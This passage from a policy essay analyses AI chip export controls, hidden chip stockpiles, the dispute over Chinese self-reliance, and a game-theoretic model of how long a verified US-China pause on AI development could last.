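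Developers might also avoid the limit by training one model across many small clusters, each legal. *The Closing Window* suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a competent developer might disguise the traffic. Frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing better methods for this kind of training.

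### Buying chips before the ban

A government that expects a ban on advanced AI development has a reason to buy chips beforehand and hide some of them. *The Closing Window* warns that such stockpiles could undermine a ban before it starts. Chips wear out slowly, so a hidden stock would keep most of its computing power for years, and better algorithms would let it do more.

The stockpile could also be small. A state that hid 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Those chips would be only 0.2% of the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's stock. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is about 130 times as large as such a stockpile.

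Some plans would track only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon far outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. Even a government that complies would struggle to prove it, since some of its AI chips may be in secret military data centres that it does not want foreign inspectors to enter. Satellite images, electricity records and supply-chain documents could help, but they give less assurance than an inspection.

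Customers who rent computing power can stockpile much less, because they never own the chips. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer those buyers towards cloud services. The November rule limits Chinese companies' access to cloud services, and its grace period gives them a reason to train as much as they can before 17 February.

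### The dispute over self-reliance

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that denying China American chips could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. On this view, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep using its software, and Huawei will have fewer customers. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) also say that tighter controls speed up domestic alternatives, though Global Times is a state newspaper with an obvious interest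 in discouraging the controls.

Chatham House argues that chips will not be a permanent chokepoint. It cites smuggling, DeepSeek's cheap and competitive models, and the Mate 60 Pro, a phone Huawei released in 2023 despite controls on 5G technology. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) adds that Z.AI built GLM-5, a strong coding model, entirely on Chinese chips.

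These cases show that Chinese companies can get good results under controls, but not that the controls made them progress faster. DeepSeek still used Nvidia chips for V3. Chatham House credits DeepSeek's success partly to synthetic data, some of which may have come from American models. Z.AI's experience since GLM-5 also suggests domestic chips are not yet enough, because the rule on rented compute could delay its next flagship model.

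The Asia Society essay replies that the controls cannot have created China's drive for self-sufficiency, because the government has pursued it since 2014, spending hundreds of billions of dollars and wasting billions of them. According to the essay, the controls made Chinese companies use worse hardware in the years when AI was growing fastest. Chinese chip designers also compete with Nvidia and AMD for the same production and packaging lines at TSMC. If Chinese companies could buy finished Nvidia modules, Huawei would have more of its own chips left to export. But Paul Triolo, also at the Asia Society, wants to lift the controls on memory chips and roughly restore the rules that applied before 2022.

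Anthropic agrees with the essay. Its policy chief, Chhabra (2025), told senators that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic attributes the current American lead in compute to both innovation and export controls. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial stake in the answer, because Nvidia would sell the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

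The two sides in effect disagree about whether Huawei lacks customers or parts. For now it lacks parts, especially high-bandwidth memory, and extra demand can't quickly increase the supply. Over time, revenue from a guaranteed home market could pay for the factories that make the parts. Epoch AI already expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink considerably by 2028. So Huang's warning is weak for the next two years but stronger for the 2030s.

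Selling chips would not necessarily keep China dependent either. When the United States offered the H200, China approved only some imports and attached conditions meant to protect its push for self-reliance, according to Brookings. Rhodium Group also describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips. Chips that China has already bought give the seller little leverage, because they keep working after sales stop and the seller can threaten only to withhold future deliveries. Rented chips give the owner more leverage, since the owner can switch them off.

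Chatham House would combine limits on training compute, restrictions on what users can ask the most advanced models to do, and identity checks on cloud customers. A developer would find all three harder to evade than one. But they would not affect models people have already downloaded, and they would leave gaps unless allied countries applied them together.

### Using an advantage before it fades

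A leader that expects its advantage to shrink has a reason to use it soon. Rhodium Group attributes this reasoning to Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls, who think the United States has a limited window to use its lead in compute before AI systems can build their successors without human help (full recursive self-improvement). By that reasoning, if China's own chips will narrow the compute gap by 2030, the United States should press hardest now. At the extreme, a government might consider sabotage or an attack on data centres, which *The Closing Window* lists among the possible last resorts for enforcing an international ban.

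In the starting case of the lag formula, a fully cut-off developer falls another seven months behind every year, so waiting leaves it worse off. Because it can see this coming, it may accept risks that it would refuse if it were level with the leader, such as stealing weights or skipping safety tests. According to scaling01, Chinese companies do test less before a release, but nobody has shown that export controls are the reason. The Asia Society essay reports critics' claim that the controls provoked China's restrictions on rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need.

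How much these pressures matter depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. According to Brookings, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that policy should depend on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or heading for a long plateau. If it is accelerating, they want the United States to tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them. In February 2026, Brookings agreed that policy should depend on the pace of AI progress, but concluded that controls should loosen because progress seemed to have stalled.

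That premise no longer holds. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the industry's sharp acceleration began around the summer. By Brookings' reasoning, the case for strict controls is now much stronger.

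If the decisive period falls within the next two years, the slow pressures hardly matter. Algorithmic progress would not yet let 16 chips reach the permitted level of ability, at least at the threefold rate, and Huawei would still be short of memory. If the decisive period is ten years away, both pressures could undo the controls before then. But a short deadline worsens the other kind of instability, and controls that work well can still be dangerous throughout those two years, because a rival that also expects a decisive advantage in that time has the most reason to take risks.

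### Gan's agreement game

The two sides could instead agree to stop together. Gan examines how long such a pause could last if both countries can cheat. The paper assumes the same follower as before, which is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

Both countries could gain from a mutual pause. In the scenario Gan simulates, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a 36-month pause with continued safety research cuts that to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing top-level AI also makes the other's programme safe. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

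The game itself uses lower risks, which were chosen separately. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over the technology is worth another 4, which they share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

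| What the country does | What the rival does | The country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses and never responds | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Inspections can change this. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme, and w the number of months in which the rival can still respond usefully. Gan calls w the response window. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − exp(−mw). A country that is caught ends up in an open race worth 1.0, while one that escapes detection gets 3.2. Pausing honestly is the better choice if

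m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w.

With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate m must be at least 0.032, which means cheating takes 31 months to detect on average. This gives only a 32% chance of catching a country in time, but that is enough to deter cheating because the country gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

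Inspections also cost money, and Gan sets each country's cost at 27 × m. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

The window shrinks during the pause, even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that chip stocks keep doubling every six months while both countries' models stay frozen. A follower that breaks out later has more chips, so it needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level.

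| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Detections a month needed | Payoff from pausing, after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9. After that, the burden of inspections strong enough to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause, and both countries would rather race. By month 24, the payoff from pausing is 0.70, while the payoff from racing is still 1.0. For comparison, Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a motivating case, includes a five-year pause.

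### What lengthens the pause

Halving the cost of inspections keeps Gan's agreement workable until month 31.8. By then, a secret programme could not catch up before the planned restart at month 36. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a secret one is detected, and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

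Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check what companies do with their chips. Each company would log every job and publish how much compute goes to customers, safety work and research that makes models more capable, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. They concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try hard to cheat. Nobody can convert this into extra months of cooperation, because Gan chose the inspection cost without evidence.

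The agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying that reduction to the game lowers the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspections, so a window of 5.4 months is enough and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

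Controls on the follower's chips have mixed effects. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement to start at Gan's baseline cost. A large compute gap therefore makes a pause easier to enforce. But it also makes the pause less attractive to one side if the stronger country would win most of the control in a race. If the leader expects 55% of control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9. Gan varies the compute gap and the shares of control separately, so the model doesn't show which effect is larger.

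Gan does not consider an agreement that also stops both countries from adding chips. In the same equations, a follower whose research capacity doesn't grow needs about 15 months to catch up, whether it starts in the first month or the fortieth, so its window would stop shrinking. This assumes that no better algorithms reach the follower's secret programme during the pause.

The exact dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. The model also treats being overtaken temporarily as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause still loses the race to top-level AI, because the leader restarts on schedule and gets there first. If only the final winner matters, the follower gains nothing by breaking out. The leader's threat to respond may also be empty. With the simulated 80% risk from racing, the leader would initially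 prefer waiting to resuming the race, so inspections deter nobody until month 6.1, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. Despite these objections, a pause that lets chips accumulate still becomes harder to police each month.

### Proposals that restrict research

Scher and colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces the limits on training and places new chips only in monitored data centres. The coalition would also ban some research, because algorithms could still improve under a limit on compute. The ban would cover work that makes general-purpose models more capable or helps developers evade inspection, but would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

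They think inspectors could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research. Inspectors would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method in a training run would suggest forbidden research.

Finding the chips already in use would take intelligence agencies and police as well as sales records. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Software locks wouldn't be enough either, because owners could refuse to install them.

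The proposal's biggest weakness, as Scher and colleagues admit, is that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to it. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with coordination with China and continued export controls. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

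A halt also leaves the chips in place. A state that openly quit the agreement with a million H100s it could link together would need about two weeks to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's. The coalition would keep adding new chips to monitored sites, so the stock a state could seize would grow every year. Scher and colleagues estimate that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and factories instead. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can continue using existing AI, and to rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement. Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting progress and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder. Gan's shrinking window is one reason to expect a worse position.

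Critics also fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That reply depends on somebody being able to control it, but their main argument for a halt is that probably nobody could. The reply is therefore less persuasive to readers who accept the main argument.

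A shorter slowdown might provide time to settle some of this. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in research by about a year. They think a year is probably too little and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan or Plan A.

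Restrictions on research may be the hardest part to verify. Researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and governments may not open their classified programmes to inspectors. The restrictions also depend on people doing the research. *The Closing Window* warns that the restrictions would work far less well once AI systems could do the research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this shift has begun. If AI systems did the research, interviews would reveal little, and inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing.

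The same paper sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could undo them. They could later strengthen weak enforcement or poor monitoring. Chips that have spread widely would be difficult to recover, and better algorithms or a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. The paper therefore recommends cheap early steps that do not themselves stop AI development, such as chips that must prove their location to work and inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies.
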